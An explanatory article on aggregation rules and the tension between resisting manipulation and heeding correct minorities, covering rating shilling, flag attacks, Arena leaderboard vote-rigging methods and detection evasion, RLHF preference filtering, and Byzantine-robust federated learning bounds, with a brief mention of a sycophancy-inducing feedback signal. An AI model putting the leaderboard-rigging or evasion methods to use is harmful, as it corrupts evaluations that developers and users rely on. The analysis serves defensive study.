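# Resisting manipulation while heeding correct minorities when ratings and feedback are combined

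## Two ways a combined rating can go wrong

An aggregation rule is a procedure that turns many people's reports into one score, ranking or decision, such as a hotel's star rating or a jury's verdict. Its designer must decide how much a small group can change the result. A tight limit protects the result from a company that pays twenty people to praise its product, but it also limits the influence of twenty people who have noticed a fault that everyone else missed. This tension now matters for artificial intelligence (AI) because developers use the combined opinions of large crowds to train their systems and to judge whether those systems are fit for release.

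### Aggregation rules

*Collective intelligence through aggregation* (Dietrich and List, 2026) defines an aggregation rule as a function that takes one judgment per person and returns a single collective judgment. It opens with a famous case that the statistician Francis Galton reported in *Nature* in 1907. Around 800 people at an English agricultural fair had guessed the weight of an ox, which was 1,198 pounds. The median guess, the middle one when all are put in ascending order, was 1,207 pounds, an error of 0.75%, while individual guesses missed by far more on average.

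The mean, which is the sum of the reports divided by their number, is much more sensitive to a wild guess than the median. If one of Galton's 800 guessers had written down a million pounds, the mean would have risen by about 1,250 pounds, more than the ox weighed, while the median would have barely moved, if at all. This is because the median minimises the total distance to all the reports, whereas the mean minimises the total *squared* distance, so a report far from the rest shifts it much more. A trimmed mean is a compromise that drops a fixed share of the highest and lowest reports and averages the rest.

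Review sites such as TripAdvisor and Amazon use aggregation rules to summarise customers' opinions. On the social network X, users write Community Notes, short comments that add context to a post. Other users rate the notes, and an algorithm uses the ratings to decide which notes to publish. Arena, a site that began in 2023 as a research project at UC Berkeley, shows visitors two anonymous answers from AI models, asks which is better, and ranks the models by the votes. Constantin (2026) reports in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* that every major AI laboratory uses the ranking, and by June 2026 Arena's paid evaluation service was earning revenue at a rate of $100 million a year.

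### Influence and attackers

Influence is how much the result changes when one rater's or one group's reports change or disappear. It can be much larger than the group's size suggests. In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) searched older votes from Arena, then called Chatbot Arena, for those whose removal would reorder the ranking most. Removing two votes, 0.003% of the total, changed which model came first.

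This did not require cheating. The site turned votes into a ranking with the Bradley–Terry model, which gives every AI model a score and assumes that the chance of one beating another depends only on the gap between their scores, ranging from even when the gap is zero to nearly certain when it is large. When the two leaders have almost equal scores, a couple of votes can swap them. Huang and colleagues found that rankings from MT-bench, which uses expert annotators and carefully constructed prompts, were notably more stable.

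An attacker is a rater who reports falsely to move the result. Computer scientists call attackers "Byzantine" when their false reports may be anything. One person can also rate from several accounts, and the technical literature calls these fake identities Sybils or shills. They are a problem because a limit on influence usually applies to each account. If one account can move a score by a hundredth, an attacker with twenty accounts can move it by a fifth.

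The number of attackers a rule can withstand depends on how closely the honest raters agree. Xie and Lui (2018), in *Mathematical Modeling of Product Rating*, calculated this for a rule that assigns a product the rating it receives most often. In their example, 25 of every 35 honest raters give the product 2 out of 5, and only 1 in 35 gives it a 5. Hired raters who all report 5 outnumber the honest 2s once they make up about 41% of all raters. Lowering the result to 1 takes slightly fewer hired raters, 37.5%, because 4 in 35 honest raters already report a 1.

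Below these shares, the honest rating still wins if enough people rate, but more ratings are needed. Xie and Lui calculate that 77 ratings are enough for an 80% chance of getting the honest answer when there are no hired raters, and 182 when hired raters who report 5 make up a fifth of the total. Above these shares, extra ratings do not help, because the hired share stays the same however many people rate.

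### Honest raters can be wrong

Xie and Lui define a product's true quality as the rating that honest users would give most often if their number grew without limit. This definition works for many purposes, but it rules out the possibility that most honest users are mistaken. *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes* (2026) also uses honest raters as the standard, because there is no agreed measure of how good a note really is. It measures robustness by how far an attack moves the estimate from the one that honest raters alone would have produced.

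Both approaches fail to separate whether a rater is honest from whether a rating is right. A system could resist attacks perfectly, by the measure just described, and still publish a mistake that most of its honest users share.

The classic reason for trusting a majority is an 18th-century theorem by Nicolas de Condorcet. If each person is independently right with the same probability, above one half, the majority becomes more reliable as the group grows. With 101 people who are each right 60% of the time, the majority is right about 98% of the time. Dietrich and List consider these assumptions very unrealistic. People talk to one another and often rely on the same evidence. When that evidence is misleading, each person's chance of being right may fall below one half. If it falls to 40%, the same calculation gives a majority of 101 people only about a 2% chance of being right, and a larger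 group would do worse.

Dietrich and List keep part of the theorem. They assume only that people *tend* to be competent, meaning roughly that situations which help people judge well are at least as likely as situations which mislead them to the same degree. Larger groups are then still more reliable overall than smaller ones. But their reliability levels off below certainty, because some situations are misleading and adding more judges doesn't change that.

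A combined rating can also go wrong when the people who choose to rate differ from those who stay silent. *Mitigating the Participation Bias by Balancing Extreme Ratings* (2025) addresses this distortion. *Needs More Ratings* (2026) reports that Community Notes contributors disproportionately flag and rate content they disagree with. Even if these contributors rate honestly, their ratings are a skewed sample of opinion.

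A correct minority is a small group of honest raters who are right where most raters are wrong. Its members may have evidence the others lack, or the training to interpret evidence that everyone has. In the data, both a correct minority and a paid campaign appear as a small cluster of ratings far from the rest.

### One hundred raters

Suppose 100 people rate whether a new electric heater is dangerous, where 0 means safe and 1 means dangerous. Eighty report 0 and twenty report 1. The mean is 20/100, or 0.2. The median is 0, because the 50th and 51st reports in ascending order are both 0. A trimmed mean that drops the 20 highest and 20 lowest reports is also 0, because the 60 reports that remain are all 0.

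In one version, the heater is safe, and the twenty reports of danger come from fake accounts that a rival manufacturer opened. The median and the trimmed mean then give the right answer, but the mean is off by 0.2. This error is large enough for the rival to trigger an inquiry if a safety office opens one whenever the score passes 0.1.

In the other version, the eighty used the heater for a week, had no trouble and honestly said so. The twenty are electricians who opened the casing and found a wire that will overheat after a few months. The right answer is now 1, and the median and the trimmed mean are as wrong as they can be. The mean is also badly wrong, but it still reflects the electricians' reports enough that the safety office, with its threshold of 0.1, would inspect the wire.

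A designer who worried mostly about the electricians could choose a rule that favours them. Dietrich and List describe quantile rules, which pick the report at a fixed position in ascending order. Taking the 90th of the 100 reports gives a result of 1. That result is right if the twenty are electricians, but if they are fake accounts, the rule gives them complete control over the result.

| Rule | Result | Error if the twenty are fake accounts (truth is 0) | Error if the twenty are specialists (truth is 1) |
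|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Median | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Trimmed mean (20 dropped at each end) | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 90th report in ascending order | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The third column shows errors of *following a false minority*, and the last column shows errors of *ignoring a correct minority*. The hundred numbers are the same in both stories, so no rule that uses only the numbers can tell the stories apart. Choosing a rule from the table therefore means choosing which error to risk, and a sensible choice depends on how likely each story is and how much harm each mistake would do. An unnecessary inquiry into a safe heater is a nuisance, but leaving a dangerous one on sale may burn down a house.

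*Needs More Ratings* cites simulations in which a coordinated 5–20% of raters could suppress the helpful notes they targeted. Twenty percent is a large share of raters for a campaign, but not an implausible one.

A designer who uses a trimmed mean has to assume a maximum number of attackers. Dropping 20 reports at each end sets that maximum at 20, though the true number may well be lower. If the assumption holds, every remaining report lies within the range of the honest reports, so attackers cannot push the result outside that range. Beyond 20, the protection starts to weaken, and a 21st report of danger would raise the trimmed mean from 0 to 1/60.

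The median is harder to shift, because it stays at 0 until half of the raters report danger. But it ignores most of what they reported. In this example, the median is 0 whether nobody or 49 people think the heater is dangerous. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (2026), which examines how to combine scores from standard tests of AI models, notes that critics of the median also say it leaves out too much information.

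### Preference training

Preference training adjusts an AI model so that it gives more of the responses people rate highly. Its best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Annotators read two responses to the same prompt and choose the better one. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) explains that developers use many such choices to fit a reward model, a second model that gives higher scores to the kind of response annotators preferred. The AI model then writes new responses, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. Developers can add other signals to the score. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. The company used it in an update to GPT-4o, which it released despite the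 doubts of some expert testers. Human choices remain part of the process. For example, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 mentions crowd workers who help through "preference selection".

This process includes an aggregation rule, even if nobody set out to design one. Reward models commonly use the same Bradley–Terry formula that ranks models on Arena. If 80 of 100 annotators prefer answer A to answer B, and these are the only votes, the gap between the two scores is set to ln(80/20), or about 1.39, which gives A a predicted 80% chance of winning. If 95 had preferred A, the gap would have been about 2.94. The dissenters affect the size of the gap, much as the electricians affected the mean, but training still pushes the model towards A.

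Developers may remove even that trace before training the reward model. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) outlines a typical pipeline in which three annotators judge each pair of responses and the developer discards any pair with less than 70% agreement. Two out of three is only 67%, so the developer keeps a pair only if all three agree. If one in five annotators in a large pool knows why the popular answer is wrong, three picked at random will all choose that answer 51.2% of the time (0.8 cubed) and all reject it 0.8% of the time (0.2 cubed). The developer discards the other 48%. A view held by a fifth of the annotators then prevails in only about 1.5% of the remaining training data. The filter would reduce the influence of dishonest annotators in the same way if they made up a fifth of the pool.

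## What attacks on rating systems have achieved

In the heater example, the rival's fake accounts made up a fifth of the raters. Attackers in published experiments have usually had a much smaller share, around 1% of the accounts or votes, but have still changed the results a lot. In most of these experiments, researchers simulate an attack by copying a platform's real ratings, adding false ones and recalculating the results. Simulated attackers face no moderators, and simulated users do not react to what they see, so the simulations show how far an attack can shift a rule's results rather than how often attacks have done so. The main exception is a 2013 experiment on a live news site. False reports can also distort Community Notes and the feedback that trains AI models, but researchers have measured attacks for longest on films, videos, news comments and leaderboards.

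### Fake profiles

A recommender system predicts which films, songs or products each user will like, often by comparing users' past ratings. In an attack known as shilling, an attacker creates accounts that look like ordinary users in most of their ratings but all give top marks to the same product. Lam and Riedl (2004), in *Shilling Recommender Systems for Fun and Profit*, simulated this attack using about a million ratings of 3,404 films by 7,463 users of the film site MovieLens. They picked 22 films to promote, ranging from one that nobody had rated to one with more than 2,600 ratings, and added as many as 100 fake profiles, equal to 1.3% of the number of real users.

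The damage depended on the algorithm. One of the two tested, called user-user, predicts your rating of a film from the ratings of the 20 people whose tastes most resemble yours. Before the attack, the average user had 0.57 of the 22 target films in their top 40 recommendations. After 100 fake profiles joined, the figure rose by 1,918%, to about 11.5 films, more than a quarter of the list. The top 40 mattered most because the median MovieLens user looked no further.

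The other algorithm, item-item, finds films with similar ratings and predicts your opinion of one from your own ratings of the others. The same attack raised the target films' presence in the top 40 from 0.24 to only about 0.52. Judging from the formulas, this is probably because item-item averages your own ratings, and fake profiles can only change which of them count. In user-user, a fake profile whose ratings resemble yours adds its top marks directly to your prediction.

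Attacks meant to bury films also worked, cutting the targets' appearances by 75% under user-user and 71% under item-item. But a cruder set of profiles, built for the same purpose without knowledge of each film's average rating, had the opposite effect under item-item, making the targets appear 333% more often. Lam and Riedl could not explain the increase. They did not measure how long any of these effects would last as real users kept rating. Because a long-standing MovieLens user was convinced that new films were being promoted by shilling, they also looked for it on the site and found no evidence.

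### Hired accounts and the "Not Interested" button

An attacker can also pay real people. Lam and Riedl mention eBay members who bought good feedback from other members. *With a Little Help From My Friends* (De Toni, Consonni and colleagues, 2026) cites more recent research that put the price of getting 100 real users to interact with a chosen profile at between $0.80 and $3. These accounts are harder for a platform to detect than fake ones because they belong to real people.

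For a product with 100 honest ratings, reaching the 41% threshold in Xie and Lui's model would take about 70 hired raters, who would cost roughly $2 at the upper of these prices. A written review from a verified buyer would presumably cost much more than a click, since the attacker may also have to pay for the product.

De Toni and colleagues simulated what a small organised group could do with the "Not Interested" button on a video site. They used data from Kuaishou, a large Chinese platform, and a recently proposed type of recommender designed to keep the share of unwanted videos below a chosen ceiling. The system gives each video a risk score for each user and hides videos that score above a threshold. The threshold is the same for everyone and is set using flags from a sample of users. If some of those users flag videos they don't mind, the system overestimates how many unwanted videos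 people see and tightens the filter for the whole site.

The guarantee for honest users still holds under attack, and it becomes stricter. Suppose the ceiling on the expected share of unwanted videos is α, and *K* of the *Q* users in the sample are attackers who flag a share *r* of what the system shows them. The expected share for everyone else is then at most α − *rK*/(*Q* + 1), or zero if that is negative. With a ceiling of 5%, and 1% of users flagging everything, at most about 4% of the videos honest users see would be unwanted, on average.

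Users get worse recommendations as a result. When the filter removes a video, the system replaces it with one the user has already watched without complaint, and under the strongest attack up to 80% of recommendations were repeats. In the worst case, where the attackers knew the platform's hidden risk scores, about 40 accounts (1% of the users in the sample) cut a standard measure of ranking quality by up to 20%. In a smaller test with about eight accounts that each flagged a tenth of their videos, attackers who knew the scores cut quality by about 10%, while attackers who could see only the number of likes cut it by about 2%. The simulation recalculated the filter's threshold without retraining the recommender or following users over time, so it does not estimate how long the harm would last.

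A few accounts can have such a large effect because honest users rarely flag videos. On average, they flag about 0.002% of the videos they see. If 1% of users instead flagged one in every hundred videos they saw, they would produce about five-sixths of all flags on the site.

But the attackers could not choose what to suppress. When they flagged only videos from one category, that category lost no more exposure than when they flagged the same number at random, because the threshold depends on how many recommended videos people flag, regardless of topic. De Toni and colleagues propose setting a separate threshold for each user, which in their tests reduced an attack's effect on other users. This would also limit an honest group that recognised harmful videos early, because its flags would mostly protect its own members.

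### One early vote

On many sites, people see the current score before they vote. Muchnik, Aral and Taylor (2013), in *Social Influence Bias*, tested how that score affects later votes on a news site they agreed not to name. Over five months they randomly gave some new comments a single upvote, gave others a single downvote and left the rest alone. The experiment covered 101,281 comments (Dizikes 2013, *Views you can use?*). Random assignment was needed to separate the effect of an early score from the effect of a comment's quality.

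The next person to see a comment with a false upvote was 32% more likely to upvote it, and these comments finished with ratings 25% higher on average than untouched ones. Some readers followed false downvotes, but others voted the comments back up, and the two responses cancelled out in the long-run ratings (Taylor 2013, *Science paper on Social Influence Bias*).

Taylor reports that the share of upvotes changed within the groups of voters studied, which suggests that the early score altered people's opinions, or at least the opinions they expressed. Taylor found little evidence that a high score attracted different voters, such as people who upvote everything. Readers followed a false upvote on stories about politics, business, and culture and society, but not on those about economics, IT or general news.

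This is the best evidence that an attack can work on real users, and it shows a weakness in any defence that limits what one account can do. The attacker cast only one vote, and honest readers added the rest of the increase. If a comment would otherwise have finished with a score of 20, a 25% rise adds five points, and a moderator who later deletes the false vote removes only one of them. The early vote also violates the assumption in Condorcet's theorem that people judge independently, because each new voter has partly copied the last.

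### Votes on AI leaderboards

Arena hides the models' names until after the vote. Two research groups warned its developers in 2024 that this protection was weak, because models have recognisable writing styles. The groups then ran simulations on about 1.7 million of the site's past votes.

*Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) showed that a simple program could tell with more than 95% accuracy whether an answer came from a chosen model. An attacker who then voted for that model whenever it appeared could usually raise it one place with fewer than 1,000 votes. Moving the fifth-placed model to first took 3,127 votes. But the leaderboard site picks models at random, so the attacker would have had to submit about 206,000 prompts to get that many chances to vote. A daily limit on prompts would therefore be a serious obstacle.

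*Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (Min, Pang and colleagues, 2025) describes how an attacker can raise a target model's ranking by voting in matches where it doesn't appear. Arena fits the scores of all its models together, using the Bradley–Terry formula, so a vote between two models can also affect the position of a third. For example, if model A is just above the target, a false vote for model B over model A helps the target overtake A. An attacker can therefore use almost every match. In the paper's simulation, 20,000 false votes, about 1.2% of the total, raised the target by about ten places on average, compared with about four for an attacker who voted only when the target appeared.

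The ten-place rise was in the lower half of the table, from roughly 92nd to 82nd of 129 models, and the simulated attacker knew which models were answering. In a smaller test with 25 models, where the attacker had to identify them, the average gain was between three and five places. Neither group directly measured how long the effect lasted, but Min and colleagues added as many as 100,000 honest votes to the false ones, and the target lost about one place at most. Honest votes cancel false ones only if they happen to go against them, and diluting the effect would take many more.

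In January 2025 Arena's developers said they knew of no attempt to manipulate the ranking. The site has since become a business, and the reward for manipulating the ranking has probably increased.

### Why sparse ratings help an attacker

All these attacks were easiest where honest opinions were few. If three customers have honestly rated a new toaster 2 out of 5, two fake ratings of 5 leave the median at 2. Three fake ratings raise it to 3.5, halfway between the two middle ratings. With four, most of the ratings are fake, so the attacker can set the median to 5 or any other rating.

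The median resists any group smaller than half of the people who rated a given item. An attacker with *n* + 1 accounts can control the median of an item with *n* honest ratings, whether the site has a thousand users or a billion. Four accounts are enough for an item with three honest ratings, and on a site the size of the MovieLens sample they are about 0.05% of users. Attackers can therefore be a very small share of a platform's users and still be the majority of raters on many of its products.

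The experiments fit this arithmetic. Under Lam and Riedl's user-user algorithm, the number of ratings a film already had accounted for 87% of the variation in how much it gained from an attack, and films with few ratings gained most. On Arena, models near the bottom of the table had fewer votes than those higher up, and moving them took on average only 30% as many false votes. It took 381 false votes to raise the 129th-ranked model four places, and 3,127 to raise the fifth-ranked model to first.

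New products are also the ones that sellers most want to promote. Lam and Riedl suggest starting them off with ratings from a trusted source, such as professional critics. Adding ten critics' ratings to the toaster's three would raise the number of fake accounts needed from four to fourteen. But sparse ratings help honest newcomers as much as dishonest ones. If the first three customers missed a fault, four electricians can correct the median. Once 3,000 satisfied customers have rated the toaster, neither four electricians nor four fake accounts will move the median.

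### What detection costs

A platform can try to find and remove false ratings, but watching for a fall in overall accuracy is not enough. The strongest attacks in Lam and Riedl's study raised the average prediction error by no more than 0.023 of a star, because they affected only a few films out of thousands. Most detection methods instead look for accounts or ratings that differ from the rest.

*Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* tests a method for detecting suspicious users. The method estimates from past votes how often ordinary users choose each model, then calculates how unlikely a given user's votes would be if that user were ordinary. It flags the user if the votes are unlikely enough. The researchers set the cut-off so that 1% of ordinary users would be flagged by chance.

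When attackers are rare, a test with a 1% false-alarm rate can flag more honest users than attackers. Suppose a site has 100,000 users, of whom 100 are attackers. The test catches 90 of the attackers but also flags 999 of the 99,900 honest users, so about 92% of the flagged users are honest.

The true false-alarm rate could well be higher than the 1% the test is set to, because that setting is accurate only if all honest users share the same tastes, apart from chance. If most visitors prefer the friendlier explanation, a programmer who always prefers the answer whose code runs will look more unusual with every vote. Among honest users, the test is therefore most likely to flag those whose votes contain something new. To measure the real false-alarm rate, a platform would need another way to tell which of its unusual users were honest, which would make the test largely unnecessary.

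Attackers can also avoid detection by casting some normal votes. In Min and colleagues' simulation, an attacker who did this about 20% of the time reduced the detection rate to 20% and kept more than 85% of the gain. An honest dissenter has no reason to disguise their votes this way. A possible countermeasure is to publish a slightly altered ranking and look for users whose votes follow the alterations, but this also misleads every honest reader of the leaderboard.

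Another kind of filter removes surprising votes without trying to identify attackers. Min and colleagues discarded every vote against a model whose past record gave it more than a 70% chance of winning. The attacker still gained six or seven places, compared with nine or ten without the filter. The filter also discards honest votes. If the Bradley–Terry formula gives one model an 80% chance of beating another, 20% of honest voters should prefer the weaker model, and the filter discards their votes. It keeps all the votes for the favourite, which then appears to win every time. A filter with a 90% threshold discards fewer honest votes, but it barely reduced the attacker's gain.

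Huang and colleagues examined the two votes whose removal changed the leader of Arena's older ranking. In each, one of the two leading versions of GPT-4 had lost to a much weaker model, ranked 43rd in one case and 45th in the other. An AI judge considered both votes untypical of what users would prefer. A filter for surprising votes would remove both, but the votes alone don't show whether the two people were careless or malicious, or had noticed a real mistake.

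Trimming has a drawback even when there is no attack. *Recommending under Threat of Manipulation* (2013), a small simulation with MovieLens data, left out the ratings that fitted a recommender's predictions worst. It then added fake profiles to promote four films, one at a time. The table gives the average prediction error and how far the attacks raised the promoted film's predicted rating, both in stars on a five-point scale.

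| Share of ratings ignored | Average error | Rise when fake profiles equal 1% of users | Rise when they equal 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.67 | 0.44 | 0.61 |
| 20% | 0.69 | 0.45 | 0.42 |
| 30% | 0.71 | 0.40 | 0.37 |
| 40% | 0.73 | 0.31 | 0.62 |
| 50% | 0.75 | 0.18 | 0.57 |

Each increase in trimming made the predictions less accurate, but it did not always give more protection. Ignoring half of the ratings worked well against the small attack and hardly at all against the large one. A plausible reason is that a large group of fake profiles can pull the predictions towards its own ratings, so that the honest ratings fit badly. Only four films were attacked, too few to give much weight to any single figure. The steady loss of accuracy is a more reliable result because it does not depend on which films the attacker chose.

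Coordination doesn't reliably indicate dishonesty either. De Toni and colleagues describe earlier research in which fans of a little-known musician reordered their playlists together, and a group that controlled as little as 0.01% of the training data made the musician much more visible. The fans meant what they reported, but a filter that removed every group of coordinated accounts would have removed them too.

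Some defences are based on how raters behave, whatever their opinions. Min and colleagues suspended users who gave the same response in 100 matches in a row, which removed 80% of the gain from the crudest attack and would rarely affect honest voters. Limits on the number of votes, puzzles that are hard for bots and compulsory logins all make extra accounts harder to use, but they also affect honest raters. A daily limit set at the median user's activity, one of the options proposed for Arena, would restrict the more active half of its honest users, and some people will not vote at all if they have to log in. However, these checks do not depend on whether raters agree with each other, so an electrician who disagrees with everyone else can pass them as easily as a satisfied customer can.

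## What a fixed limit on influence costs

Some fake accounts will pass every behavioral check. A platform that expects this must limit how far any small group can move the result. The limit also restrains honest groups, and recent mathematical work shows how much accuracy a platform must lose under any such rule.

Most of this work concerns federated learning, in which hospitals, phones or other participants train a shared AI model without pooling their data. Each participant calculates how the model should change to fit its own data better and sends that change, a long list of numbers, to a central server, which combines the changes using an aggregation rule. A hospital with a hacked computer is an attacker, and a hospital with unusual patients may be a correct minority. The results also apply to ordinary ratings, since a rating is a list of one number.

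### Why no rule can tell the two groups apart

The central argument has three premises.

1. The rule's only input is the reports.
2. Attackers can submit any reports they like, including the ones an honest group would submit.
3. The rule stays accurate against its assumed number of attackers. In particular, if everyone else is honest and agrees, the result is the value they agree on.

A rule built to withstand 20 attackers among 100 raters must return 0 when 80 raters report 0 and 20 report 1, as in the heater example, because the 20 could all be attackers. If the 20 are electricians instead, the rule receives the same 100 numbers and still returns 0. In general, when everyone else agrees, a correct minority no larger than the assumed number of attackers has no effect on the result.

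Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020) argue in *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing* that when one participant's update looks "weird" in federated learning, the server cannot know whether that participant is an attacker or a valuable source of specialised data.

A compromise between 0 and 1 only splits the error between the two cases. A result of *z* is off by *z* if the twenty are fake accounts and by 1 − *z* if they are electricians, so the two errors add up to 1 whatever rule the designer picks.

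### Ways to weaken the premises

A platform often has evidence besides the reports. For the heater, opening one casing would settle the question. Some federated systems keep a sample of data on the server and test each proposed change against it. Chen, Zhang and Huang (2025), in *Trade-off in Estimating the Number of Byzantine Clients in Federated Learning*, note that this is not always possible, because a representative sample may resemble the participants' private data.

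Remembering earlier reports can help too. *Delayed Momentum Aggregation* (2025) considers a server that receives reports from only some of the participants in each round. If attackers are the majority in a round, no rule that uses only that round's reports can reliably identify them. Even if only 20 of 100 raters are attackers, they will be the majority on about 5% of products when a site asks five raters at random about each one. Past reports might reveal the attackers, but a system that relies on track records loses some of the honest information from newcomers.

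Attackers may also fail to copy honest raters well. *FUSE* (2026) compares filters for federated learning. An existing filter, which screens updates by their size, rejected 22–36% of submissions from the honest participants whom the model served worst and 61–69% of attackers' submissions. The paper's proposed filter rejected at most 10% of those honest submissions and at least 86% of the attackers'. Existing rules can therefore reject more honest submissions than necessary, and a better rule can reduce both kinds of error, at least against the attacks tested.

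An attacker who carefully copies an honest participant can get past any such filter. Karimireddy and colleagues tested this with 25 participants learning to recognise handwritten digits, where different participants held different digits. Five attackers all sent exact copies of one honest participant's updates, which made that participant's data seem more common than it was. With plain averaging, the model still reached 92.7% accuracy. It reached 64.3% with the median, applied to each number in the updates separately, and 37.3% with Krum, a rule that picks the single update closest to its neighbours.

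To copy a group, an attacker needs as many accounts as the group has members, so a platform can help correct minorities by reducing the number of possible attackers. If identity checks guaranteed that at most five of the hundred raters were fake, the site could use a trimmed mean that drops five reports at each end. With 20 electricians reporting danger, 15 of their reports would remain among the 90 left, and the result would be about 0.17 instead of 0.

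Another option is to make the rule fall back to the status quo, as in the voting rules described in *Reality-Aware Social Choice* (2017). Fake voters should be unable to change the status quo against the will of the genuine voters, and genuine voters should still be able to change it against the will of the fake ones. If 20% of the votes are fake, a proposal should need more than 60% of all votes, so that it cannot pass without the support of over half of the genuine voters. The genuine voters have 80% of the votes and can still pass it. As the fake share rises, the required majority rises and the genuine share falls. They meet when a third of the votes are fake, which is the limit the paper reports. The paper also reports that using the status quo this way gets around known lower bounds for voting with fake identities.

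*Safe Voting* (2020) extends the idea to other kinds of decision, including scores. The outcome must lie between the status quo and what the genuine voters want. Neither scheme would let 20 electricians force a recall, but both show that a rule can produce an answer other than the two camps' own. Another such answer would be "disputed, so inspect it". If the 20 turned out to be fake accounts, the inspection would be wasted.

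### How large the error must be

The argument so far covers only the case where everyone outside the minority agrees. To measure the cost more generally, researchers use a definition that Allouah, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *Fixing by Mixing*, introduced. Let *n* raters submit reports *x*₁, …, *xₙ*, and let *f* of them be attackers. Call the honest raters *S*, their average report *x̄ₛ*, and the variance of their reports (the average squared distance from *x̄ₛ*) *vₛ*. A rule *A* is (*f*, κ)-robust if, for every possible set *S* of *n* − *f* raters,

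(*A*(*x*₁, …, *xₙ*) − *x̄ₛ*)² ≤ κ · *vₛ*.

The squared error is never more than κ times the variance among honest raters. This condition must hold for every possible *S* because nobody knows which raters are honest. A smaller κ is better. If κ is 0.25, the result is always within half a standard deviation of the honest average. If the honest raters all agree, *vₛ* is zero and the result must equal the value they agree on, which is the third premise of the argument above.

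Chen and colleagues asked what happens when the assumed number of attackers, *f̂*, is larger than the true number, *f*. They proved that any rule that is robust against *f̂* attackers, with any finite κ, must satisfy

κ ≥ *f̂* / (*n* − *f* − *f̂*)

when only *f* attackers are present. The proof uses the same pattern of reports as the heater example.

1. Let *n* − *f̂* raters report 0 and *f̂* raters report 1.
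2. The rule has to allow for the possibility that the *f̂* raters who report 1 are the attackers. The rest would then be honest and in complete agreement, with a variance of zero, so the result must be 0.
3. Now suppose that the *f* real attackers are all among those who reported 0. The *n* − *f* honest raters include everyone who reported 1, so their average is *p* = *f̂*/(*n* − *f*).
4. The result is 0, so the squared error is *p*². The variance of reports that are all 0 or 1 is *p*(1 − *p*).
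5. The definition requires *p*² ≤ κ*p*(1 − *p*), and therefore κ ≥ *p*/(1 − *p*), which equals *f̂*/(*n* − *f* − *f̂*).

The table gives this minimum for 100 raters.

| Assumed number of attackers | Minimum κ if there are none | Minimum κ if all of them are present |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.11 | 0.13 |
| 20 | 0.25 | 0.33 |
| 40 | 0.67 | 2 |
| 49 | 0.96 | 24.5 |

If there are no attackers but the method assumes 20, the result can be at least half a standard deviation from the honest average. If it assumes 40, the gap can be at least 0.8 of a standard deviation (the square root of 0.67). These are worst cases, and trimming both ends may add no error when honest reports are spread evenly around their average.

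Yang, Shi and Li (2025), in *On the Tension between Byzantine Robustness and No-Attack Accuracy in Distributed Learning*, had already found that, when there are no attackers, the worst-case error rises with the number of attackers a rule can tolerate. The trimmed mean achieves exactly the lowest possible worst-case error in that case, so no rule that tolerates 20 attackers does better by this measure.

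When attackers are present, researchers still cannot guarantee a κ as low as the minimum. Chen and colleagues describe a rule whose κ is at most 84 times the minimum, which proves that the formula grows at the right rate but is a weak guarantee. Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026), in *Byzantine Machine Learning*, found much tighter bounds for MultiKrum, a popular rule that averages the reports with the closest neighbours. For 100 raters and 20 attackers, their formulas give MultiKrum a κ between 1.3 and 4.4, while the minimum for any rule is 0.33.

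### Guessing the number of attackers

A designer could reduce this problem by assuming fewer attackers, but guessing too low is more dangerous than guessing too high. In the heater example, a 21st report of danger raised the trimmed mean by only 1/60. If the 21 raters were attackers who could report six million instead of 1, the mean would rise by 100,000. Chen and colleagues use the trimmed mean to prove that a rule built for *f̂* attackers may have no finite κ once there are more. A fixed scale, such as one to five stars, limits the damage, but federated learning usually has no such scale.

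They also measured the effects of both mistakes. They divided 50,000 small photographs from ten categories among 16 participants, combined the participants' updates with a trimmed mean, and varied the assumed number of attackers. Everyone was honest in some runs, while four participants sent random numbers in others. The table gives the trained model's accuracy when the participants' photographs differed most.

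| Assumed number of attackers | Accuracy with no attackers | Accuracy with four attackers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 65.6% | 10.0% |
| 3 | 51.9% | 11.5% |
| 4 | 48.5% | 54.6% |
| 7 | 43.4% | 43.7% |

When three attackers were assumed but there were four, the model did barely better than random guessing, which would be right 10% of the time. Assuming seven attackers when there were none lowered accuracy by 22 percentage points. The same overestimate lowered it by only about two points when the participants had similar photographs. The theory predicts this smaller loss, because the permitted error is a multiple of the variance among honest participants.

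When the assumed number of attackers was four, the model did better with four attackers present than with none. This is likely because the attackers' random numbers were often the most extreme, so the rule discarded those and kept more of the honest reports than it did with no attackers, when every report it discarded was honest.

A cautious designer will overestimate the number of attackers, but the higher the estimate, the larger the honest minority that the rule can ignore.

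A rule's breakdown point is the share of attackers at which it stops giving any guarantee. This is zero for the mean, just above 20% for a trimmed mean that drops 20% at each end, and 50% for the median. No rule can do better than 50%, because at that point the attackers can give a rival answer as much support as the honest one.

The limit is lower still when honest participants have very different data. Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues proved in *Robust Distributed Learning* that the limit is then 1/(2 + *B*²), where *B* describes how quickly honest participants' proposed changes diverge as the model moves away from the one that suits them best overall. The limit is a half when *B* is 0 and a third when *B* is 1. The proof again compares two situations with identical reports but different honest participants. In a test where each participant held images of only one digit, the median, the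 trimmed mean and two other robust rules all failed once attackers made up more than a quarter of participants.

If some raters count for more than others, the harm attackers can do depends on their share of the total weight. Malkani (2026), in *Who Pays for Byzantine Robustness?*, studied six medical centres that shared a model for classifying skin lesions. One centre had 53.4% of the images. When Malkani weighted each centre's contribution to the median by its number of images, that centre alone determined the result, and when it attacked, the model's accuracy fell to about 12%, close to random guessing.

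### When honest raters differ and nobody attacks

Robust rules can fail even if every rater is honest. In an example from Karimireddy and colleagues, 51 honest participants report −1 and 50 report 1. The average is about −0.01, but the median and Krum both give −1, so almost half of the participants have no effect on the result.

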